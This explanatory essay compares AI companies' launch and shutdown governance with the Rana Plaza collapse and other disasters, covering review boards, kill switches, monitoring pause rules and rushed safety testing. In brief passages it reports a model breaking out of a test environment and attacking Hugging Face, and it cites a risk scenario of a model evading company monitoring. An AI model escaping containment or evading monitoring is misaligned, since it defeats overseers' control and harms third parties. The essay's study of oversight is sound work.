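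The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company who choose some of its directors, normally hear about the decision after it has been made. The exception concerns *marginal risk*, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose it. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. This is a good place to require another signature. In a race between companies the argument is nearly always available, and each of them can make it about the others. (A factory owner at Rana Plaza could have said the same about the weight of his own sewing machines.)

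The Trust gained further powers in April 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). It can ask for an external review of a risk report, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. These powers help it find out whether an assessment is sound, but neither lets it stop a launch.

Google has published the least about who decides. Once a model reaches one of Google's danger thresholds, it can go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. For the most serious thresholds, that body also needs a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. The section on governance is a single paragraph that mentions clearly allocated responsibilities and legal, compliance and safety reviews. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the section thin and criticised the company's reliance on internal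 judgement. Outsiders can't tell from Google's text how independent the governance body is of the people who want to launch, though Google may well have a good committee with firm rules.

In all three companies, the people who examine the evidence advise, and senior management decides. Most businesses work this way, and it has the advantage that one identifiable person answers for a launch. The weakness is that advisers depend on the people they advise. Khan may have been in this position too, working for Rana when he inspected the pillars. In OpenAI's procedure, only the board ranks above management, and it relies on management for most of what it knows.

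Outsiders would also struggle to find out that a chief executive had gone against the review group's recommendation. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but does not promise to publish the group's recommendation. Its employees can request a summary of the recommendation, subject to limits for sensitive information. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk report. Staff who think the company has broken the policy can report it anonymously, and if the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it.

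### Going around the review board

A review group can act only on the cases that people bring to it. Before OpenAI had its present framework, it shared a deployment safety board with Microsoft, its largest investor, and major releases were supposed to get the board's approval. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without asking the board. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft's spokesman first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he confirmed that they had used one and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

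OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident. According to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, an employee stopped one of the directors in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Altman had not mentioned the test in the meeting. Around the same time, Hagey wrote, he told the directors that the safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

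A second dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version that came out in November 2023. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need to go through the safety board. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman that. This exchange was in the documents that Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, gave the directors before they dismissed Altman that month.

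Altman returned within days, and an outside law firm reviewed the affair. OpenAI said in March 2024 that the dismissal was not caused by concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That statement concerns the directors' motives and doesn't settle whether anyone misled Murati about the review.

Neither release led to a known disaster, and trying a model on a few users first is a reasonable way to learn about it. But people can most easily persuade themselves that no review is needed when the release is a limited trial or an updated version. In Savar, the factories reopened without waiting for an engineer from BUET, so nobody had to defy one.

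The current frameworks deal with part of this problem. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group has the final say when it is unclear whether a model needs review, so a lawyer's opinion, real or invented, should no longer settle the matter. Google allows staff to skip the full assessment of dangerous abilities for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, but only if the governance function accepts the risk. Both rules still depend on somebody telling the review body about the release beforehand.

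### Stopping a model that is already running

An order to stop ought to be easier to enforce in an AI company than it was in Savar. Engineers can shut down a program remotely, while closing Rana Plaza would have required keeping thousands of people out of the building. A company can also withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, although it can't recall one that users have downloaded.

*Control Room* describes a system OpenAI has built to stop its models. The system connects all the computing jobs in which the company's researchers run models, including training and evaluation, and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. If the system fails, the models stop too. This speed helps only after someone has decided to stop, and that decision could take much longer.

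An OpenAI rule from August 2026 limits part of that delay. If monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). The company estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers.

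The 30-minute rule reverses the burden of proof. At Rana Plaza, the people who wanted the building closed had to convince the owners that it was dangerous. Under this rule, doubt is a reason to stop, and the teams that get the alert don't need the chief executive's permission first. It is the clearest case in these documents of people well below the top of the company having the authority to stop work. However, the rule applies to research, and a public launch still goes through the slower procedure. OpenAI has also said less about who may restart a paused job. After a model broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI examined its paused research jobs one by one before deciding whether each could resume.

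OpenAI has since suggested a stricter condition for continuing training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that structured safety documentation should be mandatory before any of its most advanced training runs continues. The company was still writing the framework for this. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same month, its new model GPT-6 Astra already had to go through a "blocking" evaluation before staff could use it internally. This evaluation resembles the engineers' clearance at Razzaq Plaza if the people who want to use the model can't waive it. The overview doesn't specify who may waive it or who approved the public release.

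### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

The Safety Advisory Group relies on others for evidence, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI changed who supplies it. Until then, the Preparedness team did much of the work. It assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In December 2025 the company advertised for a head of preparedness to lead the framework's technical strategy and execution, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). Dylan Scandinaro, hired from Anthropic, took the job in February.

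In July, OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of that month. Other outlets repeated the story, including Engadget, whose *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) described the change as part of a restructuring. On 18 August a spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement,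 all reporting to Jain. The Next Web added this denial above its original article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. At that point the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

The two accounts differ less than the headlines do. In both, senior staff are in charge of separate risk areas, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree largely about whether several leads under one head of safety still count as a team. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on the implications of self-improving AI. It's unclear whether anyone succeeded Scandinaro as head of preparedness, a role that OpenAI had listed in its governance framework in May. The company's reply named only Jain.

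Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has reached a critical threshold, and the chief executive decides what to do about it. The appendix on decision-making doesn't mention a Preparedness team. The Next Web therefore overstates the old team's power when it says the team "owned" that call. On paper, the reorganisation didn't take the authority to stop away from anyone.

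The merger did change how concerns are escalated. A worrying result in a cybersecurity test now goes to the lead for that area, then to Jain, and presumably to Glaese, who is responsible for research as well as safety. Chen argued that the merger would give safety staff an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. This is a decent argument, because people who work alongside the engineers see problems sooner, and warnings from a separate risk team can be filed and forgotten. Critics reply that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less power to delay a product.

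Which side is right probably depends on the warning. If the remedy is a technical fix, telling a nearby engineer early will often help more than filing a formal report. If the remedy is to miss a launch date, the person raising the concern may need a manager whose own success doesn't depend on that date, and the merger makes such managers harder to find. The loss may be modest, since the chief executive could also decline the advice under the old arrangement. But if managers don't pass a concern up, neither the chief executive nor the board will hear it.

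Another drawback of splitting the work by subject is that the risks interact. OpenAI's own framework includes the possibility that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy could evade the company's monitoring, making every other danger harder to track. Someone has to combine the cybersecurity results with the rest, and under the new arrangement that person seems to be Jain.

OpenAI has also dissolved such groups before, closing its Superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Staff who want to raise a concern have had to relearn where to take it several times in little more than two years. They may have to do so again, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on the day of the denial that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

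Even so, OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August because of the model's hacking abilities. The decision shows that someone at the company could still stop work after the reorganisation. OpenAI had not said who made the decision, so it could equally have been made by a safety lead whose advice prevailed or by a chief executive who already favoured it.

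## Production pressure and how to tell that it decided

*Production pressure* is pressure on decision-makers to avoid delay. It can come from customers' orders, a deadline, a rival's plans or impatient investors. Nearly every business is under it nearly all the time, so finding it in a case where somebody ignored a warning proves very little. Pressure *decided* the case if the same people, with the same evidence but without the pressure, would have stopped.

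Production pressure is one of several possible explanations. The people in charge may not have known about the danger or understood it. They may have understood the warning and thought it was wrong. Or they may have gone ahead for a reason unrelated to output.

Three kinds of evidence help tell these apart. If managers set the date for resuming work before anyone has checked the problem, the result of the check can't be their reason for resuming. If someone mentioned the consequences of waiting at the time, they were at least thinking about them. And if people who had the same information but no deadline behaved differently, the deadline is a likely cause.

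All of this evidence can mislead. A date may be a provisional plan that everybody expects to change. People seldom write down that they are risking lives to save money, so the lack of such a statement is weak evidence of innocence. People without the deadline usually differ in other ways too, and may have decided differently for those reasons.

Pressure can also affect both sides of the rule that stopping is worthwhile when *p* > *C* / *L*. A deadline raises *C*, the cost of stopping, so even a careful owner will want slightly stronger evidence before closing. But it can also lower the estimate of *p*, because people who badly want to continue look for reasons to think the danger is small. An owner who thinks "we can't afford to close" knows that the deadline is affecting his decision, but one who persuades himself that the crack is only in the plaster may sincerely deny it.

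### What a late order costs

Bangladeshi garment factories work to shipping dates. *The Effect of Political and Labour Unrest on Productivity* (Ashraf, Macchiavello and colleagues, 2015) explains that contracts usually require the factory to deliver the goods to the port of Chittagong by a certain day. A factory that misses that day must fly the goods to their destination at its own expense. After unrest closed factories in 2024, The Daily Star (2024) reported that exporters would have to offer big discounts or pay for air freight, and that buyers might cancel some orders. Most exporters were expected to choose air freight to stay on good terms with the brands, even though it would greatly reduce their profit.

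Factory owners often have little profit to lose. Buyers have encouraged such extreme competition that some owners have accepted orders at a loss, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2024). The centre also found that buyers don't always keep to the shipping dates themselves. They have told suppliers to hold finished goods past the planned date without paying for them, and have extended payment terms to 90 days or more.

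Managers pass the pressure on to workers. Mark Anner surveyed and interviewed owners, managers and workers in Bangladesh, and a Harvard Business School summary of his study links shorter lead times (the time between order and shipment) to excessive overtime. Most of this research describes the industry years after Rana Plaza. The NYU centre thinks buyers' practices have in some ways become worse since the pandemic, so the pressure in 2013 may have been milder.

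By a rough calculation, each extra day of closure at Rana Plaza would have delayed sales of about 7.5 million taka, or $64,000 at the 2024 exchange rate. The estimate is based on an 800-worker factory whose owner put its monthly income at 50 million taka in 2024, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It applies the same income per worker to the 3,122 workers the exporters' association counted in Rana Plaza's five factories, and assumes 26 working days a month. The factories could have recovered some of those sales through overtime. Prices were lower in 2013, so the true figure was probably smaller, and the $200,000 assumed earlier for a closure would have covered at least three days.

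### Working days lost to strikes

Accounts of the collapse often add that political strikes had put the factories behind schedule. Bangladesh had 27 national strikes, known as hartals, between January and mid-May 2013, during which opposition activists blocked roads and attacked vehicles. The Dhaka Chamber of Commerce and Industry estimated that each strike day cost $200 million, including $45 million in the garment sector.

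Ashraf and colleagues checked claims of this kind against daily records from 809 production lines in 33 large factories around Dhaka. The records ran from January 2012 to July 2014 and covered 96 strike days. Strikes of one or two days made almost no difference to output. On the first day of a strike, absenteeism fell by 0.9 percentage points, and the lines ran about four minutes longer than usual. Most workers lived close enough to walk, and factories made up small losses within days.

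Longer strikes disrupted production more. The supply of cut fabric to the sewing lines began to drop on the third consecutive day of a strike, probably because deliveries weren't getting through. After five days, productivity was down by just under 1.4 percentage points, about the same effect as a 7 °C rise in temperature.

These results make it unlikely that strikes had cost the Rana Plaza factories weeks of sewing, although the 33 factories studied supplied the middle and upper end of the market, and the tenants of Rana Plaza may have coped less well. The results are weaker evidence about late shipments, because the researchers had no data on goods leaving the factories. A factory could finish an order on time and still miss the ship if its trucks couldn't use the one main highway to Chittagong. In an earlier study of trade records, Ahsan and Iqbal found that exports fell by about 6 per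 cent on a strike day and partly recovered within a week, with smaller firms hit hardest.

### Did deadlines reopen Rana Plaza?

Odhikar named some of the buyers at Rana Plaza but gave no shipping date for any order. The best hint that some orders were urgent is what one buyer did afterwards. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that soon after the collapse a senior official of a global brand flew to Pakistan to replace orders lost in the building. He made a deal with a supplier the brand had previously rejected for failing inspections of its working conditions, and flew out within hours.

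The story comes from another Pakistani supplier, and the brand is unnamed, but it is an unusually clear example of pressure deciding a case. The brand looked at the same supplier twice, and apparently the main change was how soon it needed the clothes.

The evidence on the factory owners is less direct. On Tuesday the managers twice set a time for resuming work, first after lunch and then the next morning, before anyone had done the necessary checks. The one thing that might count as a check is the subdistrict administrator's reported statement that the building was safe, and it isn't clear whether the owners heard it before they set the time.

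Managers reportedly took time cards and threatened to withhold a month's pay, and Human Rights Watch reported in 2015 that some managers threatened to fire workers. This behaviour suggests that they cared a great deal about losing another day, although no witness in the main accounts quotes an owner on the cost of a late shipment.

The bank is the obvious comparison, since its staff saw the cracks and left. According to PBS, their manager told the tellers to finish their current transactions and get out. Fazle Abed, the chairman of BRAC, credited a culture in which managers listened to staff and local branches could decide for themselves. If Abed is right, the bank might have evacuated even with a deadline. It could presumably also serve its customers from other branches, so closing this one did little harm to its business.

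Ali Badhshah, the shopkeeper, had no export deadline but still came back on Wednesday. Someone had told him on the owner's behalf that the cracks were harmless, so he may have returned only because he was misinformed. The factory managers had the same orders to fill on Tuesday, yet they sent everyone out when the cracks were new and frightening. Deadlines probably made it hard to stay closed for a second day, once the first had passed without a collapse.

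### The rally

Odhikar's report contains a different explanation for Rana's conduct. The investigators wrote that he was alleged to be bringing people to work to defy that day's strike, called by the opposition Bangladesh Nationalist Party, and to be organising a march against it. The local member of parliament, Murad Jong, was supposed to lead the march from Rana Plaza.

Shipon Sheikh, the worker from the seventh floor, gave the most detailed testimony. At about 8:30 on Wednesday, he said, Rana took him and 30 or 40 others to the first floor, asked them to join the protest and threatened to have them dismissed if they refused. Sheikh was reluctant and went back upstairs to work. He and the reporter Jabed Mustafa both said that Rana regularly used workers in this way. Badhshah saw party activists gathering outside, and Murad Jong among them with his car. (Murad Jong told Mustafa by telephone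 just after the collapse that he was still on his way, so one of these accounts must be wrong.)

According to the Pulitzer Center account, Rana insisted that employees come in as usual to defy the opposition, although it was the third day of the strike and working people in Savar generally obeyed strikes to avoid trouble. But if the factories studied by Ashraf and colleagues were typical, garment factories normally ran on strike days, and opening on that Wednesday needs no political explanation.

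The rally explains Rana's behaviour better than deadlines do. He was the landlord and had no obvious shipping date to meet, and at eight that morning he was on the phone asking for coverage of the march. The rally doesn't explain the factory managers' behaviour nearly as well. The march needed people in the street, but by 8:57 some 600 people were at work on the sixth floor alone. The manager who announced on the seventh floor that the cracks had been fixed was apparently trying to keep people at their machines.

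Both motives probably played a part. Rana wanted a crowd and an open building, the factory owners wanted a day's output, and neither had a reason to argue with the other. Rana could have shut the building if he had wanted to, regardless of what the factories had on order. The deadline is therefore a likely reason for the factory owners' decision to reopen, but a poor explanation of Rana's.

### Challenger, Sampoong and Tazreen

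The most thoroughly documented case of this kind is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. They wanted to wait for a temperature of at least 12 °C (53 °F), which was the O-ring temperature on the coldest launch so far.

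Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until "next April". Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer but took about half an hour. During the break, a senior executive told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then withdrew its objection to the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven crew members.

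The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by William Rogers, concluded in 1986 that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at NASA's urging and against their engineers' views to accommodate a major customer. The evidence for pressure is strong. The launch was already scheduled, a NASA manager complained about waiting, and Lund changed his answer within half an hour without new test results.

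Some evidence suggests that production pressure didn't decide the launch. NASA had already postponed it several times, most recently on the day of the discussion because of a faulty hatch handle and crosswinds, so its managers would accept a delay when they accepted the reason. The engineers' case also looked weaker that night than it does now. One flight with damaged seals had launched at 24 °C (75 °F), which seemed to show that temperature wasn't the problem. Nobody in the discussion had plotted the flights *without* damage. When the commission included them, it found damage on all four flights at 17 °C (63 °F) or below and on only three of the 20 warmer ones. A manager could honestly have doubted the warning that evening, though doubt wouldn't have been a good reason to launch.

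The Sampoong Department Store in Seoul collapsed shortly before 6 p.m. on 29 June 1995, killing 502 people. Its owner had changed the plans during construction and added a fifth floor. Cracks had appeared in the top-floor ceiling that April, and on the morning of the collapse they were growing fast. Managers closed the top floor and called in engineers, who warned that the structure was in danger. The executives met that afternoon and kept the rest of the store open, by most accounts because they didn't want to lose a busy day's sales.

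The store had no contract or shipping deadline to meet, so a single day's sales may be enough pressure to keep a building open. Executives could have closed only the top floor because they knew the whole building might fall but wanted to save some of the sales, or because they believed that only the ceiling was at risk. The engineers' warning makes the second explanation hard to accept for the last few hours before the collapse.

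A fire at Tazreen Fashions, a garment factory a few miles from Savar, killed at least 112 people on 24 November 2012. Many of the workers inside were on overtime to fill foreign orders. When the alarm rang, managers told workers to keep sewing, according to survivors and a government inquiry. Some managers said it was a false alarm. Locked gates blocked the way out.

Managers on the upper floors had minutes to decide and may not have known how bad the fire was, so ignorance is a more plausible excuse there than at Rana Plaza or Sampoong. It doesn't excuse the gates, which were locked before anyone smelled smoke. The fire was national news five months before the cracks appeared at Rana Plaza, so the owners there almost certainly knew what could happen when managers send people back to their machines during an alarm.

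### Calculated risk or habit

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's managers had followed their own rules and believed the launch was an acceptable risk. When she began studying Challenger, she had expected to find something like the usual explanation for such disasters, that managers knew the danger and traded safety for output.

Engineers first found hot gas damage to an O-ring in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight. They analysed it, decided the safety margin was sufficient, and flew again. The damage recurred and sometimes got worse, but each safe return made the next case easier to accept. Vaughan called this *normalisation of deviance*, in which people come to treat a known anomaly as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. Production pressure plays a large part in her account, but it acts over years by shaping what people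 regard as acceptable. By the eve of the launch, she argued, the managers did not feel they were gambling.

In terms of the decision rule, managers who knowingly trade safety for output have a fair idea of *p* and go ahead because *C* is high, or because somebody else will suffer *L*. Managers who have normalised a defect have let their estimate of *p* slide. The two views lead to different expectations:

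- People making a knowing trade should try to hide the evidence and keep themselves out of harm's way. They should stop more readily when delay becomes cheaper or the punishment for causing harm becomes heavier.
- People who have normalised a defect should have a history with it, including written reasons for accepting it each time. They should be willing to share the danger. Heavier punishment should make little difference, because they don't think they are doing anything wrong, but a newcomer who sees the defect for the first time should be alarmed.

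Rana Plaza doesn't fit either description neatly. Rana tried to keep the cracks out of the newspapers, but he then sat in the basement himself, which suggests he didn't expect the building to collapse. Everyone's first reaction to the cracks had been to evacuate, and people went back inside a day later, too soon to have got used to them. But they had got used to an overloaded building that shook when the generators ran. Habit is a good explanation for the state of the building and perhaps for the managers' faith that it would stand a little longer. The decision to reopen looks more like a gamble by people who underestimated the risk of collapse.

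The two views can also both be right about Challenger. Years of paperwork accepting O-ring damage fit Vaughan's theory well, but the remark about hats fits less well because it suggests that at least one executive knew an engineer and a manager would give different answers that night.

### One week for GPT-4o

The clearest published case of a launch date putting pressure on safety tests at an AI company is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported, in a story the Sun Journal carried, that members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the tests to meet a date set by the company's leaders, according to three people familiar with the matter. Before the testing began, OpenAI had invited staff to a party to celebrate the model. One of the three complained that the company planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

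This was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. The testers fitted the evaluations into a week, despite complaints from employees. A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, told the newspaper that a week was enough but that the timing had been "squeezed". He said the company was rethinking its approach.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said it had run extensive internal and external tests, had held back some audio and visual features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future.

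The preparedness team member's account supports part of this reply. In April he had agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held dry runs for several weeks so that it could start testing as soon as the model was ready. It also had human evaluators standing by in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI was evidently willing to spend money on the tests, but it lacked time.

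OpenAI clearly set the launch date before the checks. Nobody in the story quantified the consequences of missing it, but OpenAI presented the model on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference, and may have wanted to launch before its rival's event. The comparison with people who had no deadline doesn't help much here, because those who complained and the man who thought a week was enough all worked on the same launch or close to it.

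The launch date very probably determined how long the testing lasted, but it is much less certain that it determined the decision to launch. Staff expected the model to pass, and nobody has reported a test result that gave a reason not to release it. At Rana Plaza, the cracks had appeared before the owners chose a time to reopen, whereas OpenAI's leaders chose their date before safety testing began and then allowed a week for it.

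The fallback plan was a real safeguard, and the factory owners had nothing like it. It allowed the company to change the product after a bad result without delaying the launch. But it would work only if a week of testing was long enough to find the problem and someone had time to think about the results. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that its time would be limited too.

William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI that February, said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates. He left before the GPT-4o tests, which suggests that earlier safety work had also been rushed.

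### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing times sharply. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, told the newspaper they now had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). GPT-4 had six months of testing before its release in 2023, while testers had days for o3, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. One current tester called the shorter testing "reckless" and said it was a time for more caution (quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

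OpenAI replied that automated testing had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

Automation could explain why testing takes less time, since a computer can run overnight what once took a team weeks, and a shorter test isn't necessarily a worse one. It can't explain why some tests weren't run at all. OpenAI had committed to checking for misuse with specially trained versions of its models, for instance by training one further on biology to see how dangerous it could become. This takes custom data, outside experts and a lot of work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done it only for older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3,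 included such a result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model.

Testers also often worked on *checkpoints*, versions of a model saved before development finished. A former technical employee called it bad practice to release a model that differs from the one tested. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple software to help the model act on its own. It expected that more effort would bring out higher performance, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Its scores may therefore have understated what the model could do.

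The people who spoke to the Financial Times said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI. That is their view of the leadership's motive, and no executive has been quoted as saying it about o3. The outside testers had no launch date to meet and wanted more time, a difference from OpenAI that a deadline could explain. But testers nearly always want more time, and a delay does them almost no harm. Their complaints are better evidence when they identify a particular missing test, as they did with the specially trained models.

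The third piece of evidence comes from OpenAI's own management, in the July 2026 memo in which Mark Chen announced the merger of the safety and research teams. *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026), published in WIRED, quotes the memo. Chen told staff that the company was training models at a much faster pace and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn". As a result, he said, it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before".

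The memo is good evidence that the pace had increased and was making safety work harder, because a senior executive had little reason to invent this. It is poor evidence about any particular launch, because the quoted text includes no date, no test that staff shortened and no consequence of waiting. Chen attributed the shorter cycles to faster training rather than to rivals, and he was arguing for a reorganisation, which may have encouraged him to stress the difficulties. OpenAI had another reason to hurry by then, because it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, as The Next Web noted in its article on the merger. Some staff blamed haste for the breach that month in which a model attacked Hugging Face.

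Shorter release cycles can make a delay either more or less damaging to a company. A month's delay uses up a sixth of a six-month lead over competitors, but half of a two-month lead. On the other hand, a company that releases models often has a recent, tested one to fall back on, and each new model may bring fewer unknowns. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much the company fears losing customers during the delay. Companies now include the argument that rivals won't wait in their safety policies.

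Vaughan's theory fits this sequence rather well. In 2024 a member of the preparedness team said of the GPT-4o week, "Let's not do it again," and OpenAI promised more time. Eleven months after that launch, testers again reported having only days for testing, and the head of safety systems called the arrangement a good balance. By 2026 a senior executive was treating much shorter release cycles as a given that the safety teams had to adapt to. Nothing terrible had followed from the hurried tests of GPT-4o, which is when people stop seeing a short test as an exception.

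The sequence could also mean that OpenAI learned to test faster and no longer needed the time it had promised. It would be much easier to tell which explanation is true if OpenAI published the start and end dates of each model's tests and a list of the tests that staff had planned but dropped.

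## When a warning is overruled and when it is not

The people in charge *overrule* a warning when they know of it, could act on it, and go ahead despite it. If testers run short of time, they may have nothing to report, and then there is no warning to overrule.

Knowing of a warning means having heard that people may get hurt. A manager who has heard only that there is a crack somewhere may not know of the warning, but one who avoids the engineer because he can guess what the engineer will say knows enough. Being able to act means having the authority to stop the work or the launch. A supervisor who passes on an order to return to work overrules nobody, though he may share the blame. Going ahead usually means continuing the work or launching the product, but when a warning calls for a specific action, such as telephoning the police, doing nothing also goes against it.

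Sometimes the warning never reaches the person who decides. The Rogers commission found that the NASA officials who gave the final go-ahead for Challenger had not heard about the objections engineers raised the night before. Those officials therefore did not overrule the engineers, although people below them did.

In other cases the decision-maker can answer the warning. The best answer is a fix that removes most of the danger, provided somebody checks that it worked. Another is a second opinion from someone competent who has examined the same problem and is free to agree with the first adviser. Morton Thiokol's reversal on the O-rings was a poor second opinion because it came from the firm's own managers, who had no new results.

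The decision-maker may also accept that the danger is real but think that something else outweighs it. A doctor who offers a risky bypass operation does this without ignoring the risk. Whether such a decision counts as overruling depends on the third condition. Going *against* a warning is best understood as going ahead without a real answer to it. Decision-makers give a real answer if, before anyone knows the outcome, they acknowledge the danger and explain how it compares with the downsides of stopping. Their reasoning may still be bad, but other people can check it.

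### The owner and the factory managers

Rana meets all three conditions. Khan and the reporter Jabed Mustafa said they had warned him, he controlled the building, and he still said workers should return.

Rana's best defence would be that the subdistrict administrator reportedly declared the building safe. But there is no sign that the administrator had any engineering advice, so his word was no substitute for the specialists Khan had asked for. Rana also gave no reason that outweighed the danger, since he denied that the building was dangerous. If Khan's account of their conversation is true, Rana overruled him.

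The five factories need separate treatment because their owners and managers didn't all know the same things. Taposh, the director of New Wave Bottoms, was on the second floor when Khan arrived to inspect the pillars, so he almost certainly heard Khan's verdict. The other four factories had evacuated, so their managers knew of the cracks. Whether they also knew of a warning depends largely on whether the industrial police and the exporters' association really asked them to stop work. Khan's advice had reached at least one machine operator by Wednesday morning, so the owners could easily have learned of it.

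The factory owners probably overruled the warning too, and Taposh is the clearest example. Their case is a little less clear than Rana's because they could also say that they had relied on him as their landlord, as tenants normally do for the state of the pillars. This is a weak excuse, because Rana had an obvious interest in keeping the building open and no expertise in structures.

The production manager who announced on the seventh floor that the cracks had been fixed is harder to classify. If he knew they hadn't been repaired, he was lying to people about their safety. If his superiors had told him they had been, he thought the warning had been addressed. He also may not have had the authority to keep the floor closed.

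### Bard, March 2023

Google opened its chatbot Bard (now Gemini) to the public in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reprints a Bloomberg investigation of the launch that drew on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees.

Google asked its staff to try Bard before launching it. One of them called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third thought its scuba diving advice would probably injure or kill someone. In February an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note.

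In March, members of the group that checked products against Google's ethical principles formally warned in a risk evaluation that Bard could cause harm and wasn't ready. Jen Gennai, who led the group, overruled them, according to people familiar with the matter. Google launched Bard shortly afterwards.

Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the resulting analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. Those leaders "determined it was appropriate to move forward for a limited experimental launch", she said, with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

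In both accounts, somebody with the power to stop the launch knew about the risks and let it go ahead, but the accounts differ on who that was. The reviewers turned their findings into a warning when they concluded that Bard wasn't ready. Gennai didn't say whether that conclusion was still in the analysis sent to senior leaders, which would help to settle who overruled the reviewers. If it was, the leaders did. If it wasn't, Gennai did, and the leaders may have believed they were approving a product with known and manageable faults.

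The leaders' conditions partly addressed the warning. Better guardrails could have stopped Bard from giving diving advice at all, though Google published no comparison of Bard's answers before and after the change. The disclaimers were a weaker response. A student warned that a chatbot makes mistakes can look up a doubtful date, but a diver may not discover a mistake until he is under water. Employees also told Bloomberg that senior leaders had decided by December that the public might forgive faulty products if Google called them "experiments". If so, Google had planned to use the label before the reviewers evaluated Bard, so it can't have been a response to their findings.

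The evidence that production pressure decided this case is fairly strong. Before ChatGPT, Google was so cautious with its most advanced models that its own engineers could struggle to get access. In December 2022 its leaders declared a "code red" and accepted more risk. Gennai told the reviewers that month that a product might need to score only 80 or 85 per cent on fairness to launch, although it still needed 100 per cent on child safety. Google had held back with much the same technology until a rival launched. Its leaders may also have sincerely come to think the danger was smaller, because millions of people were using ChatGPT despite its errors without any obvious disaster.

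A Google spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams working on it. Some employees thought the checks had been sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Bloomberg reported no case of anyone being harmed by following Bard's advice.

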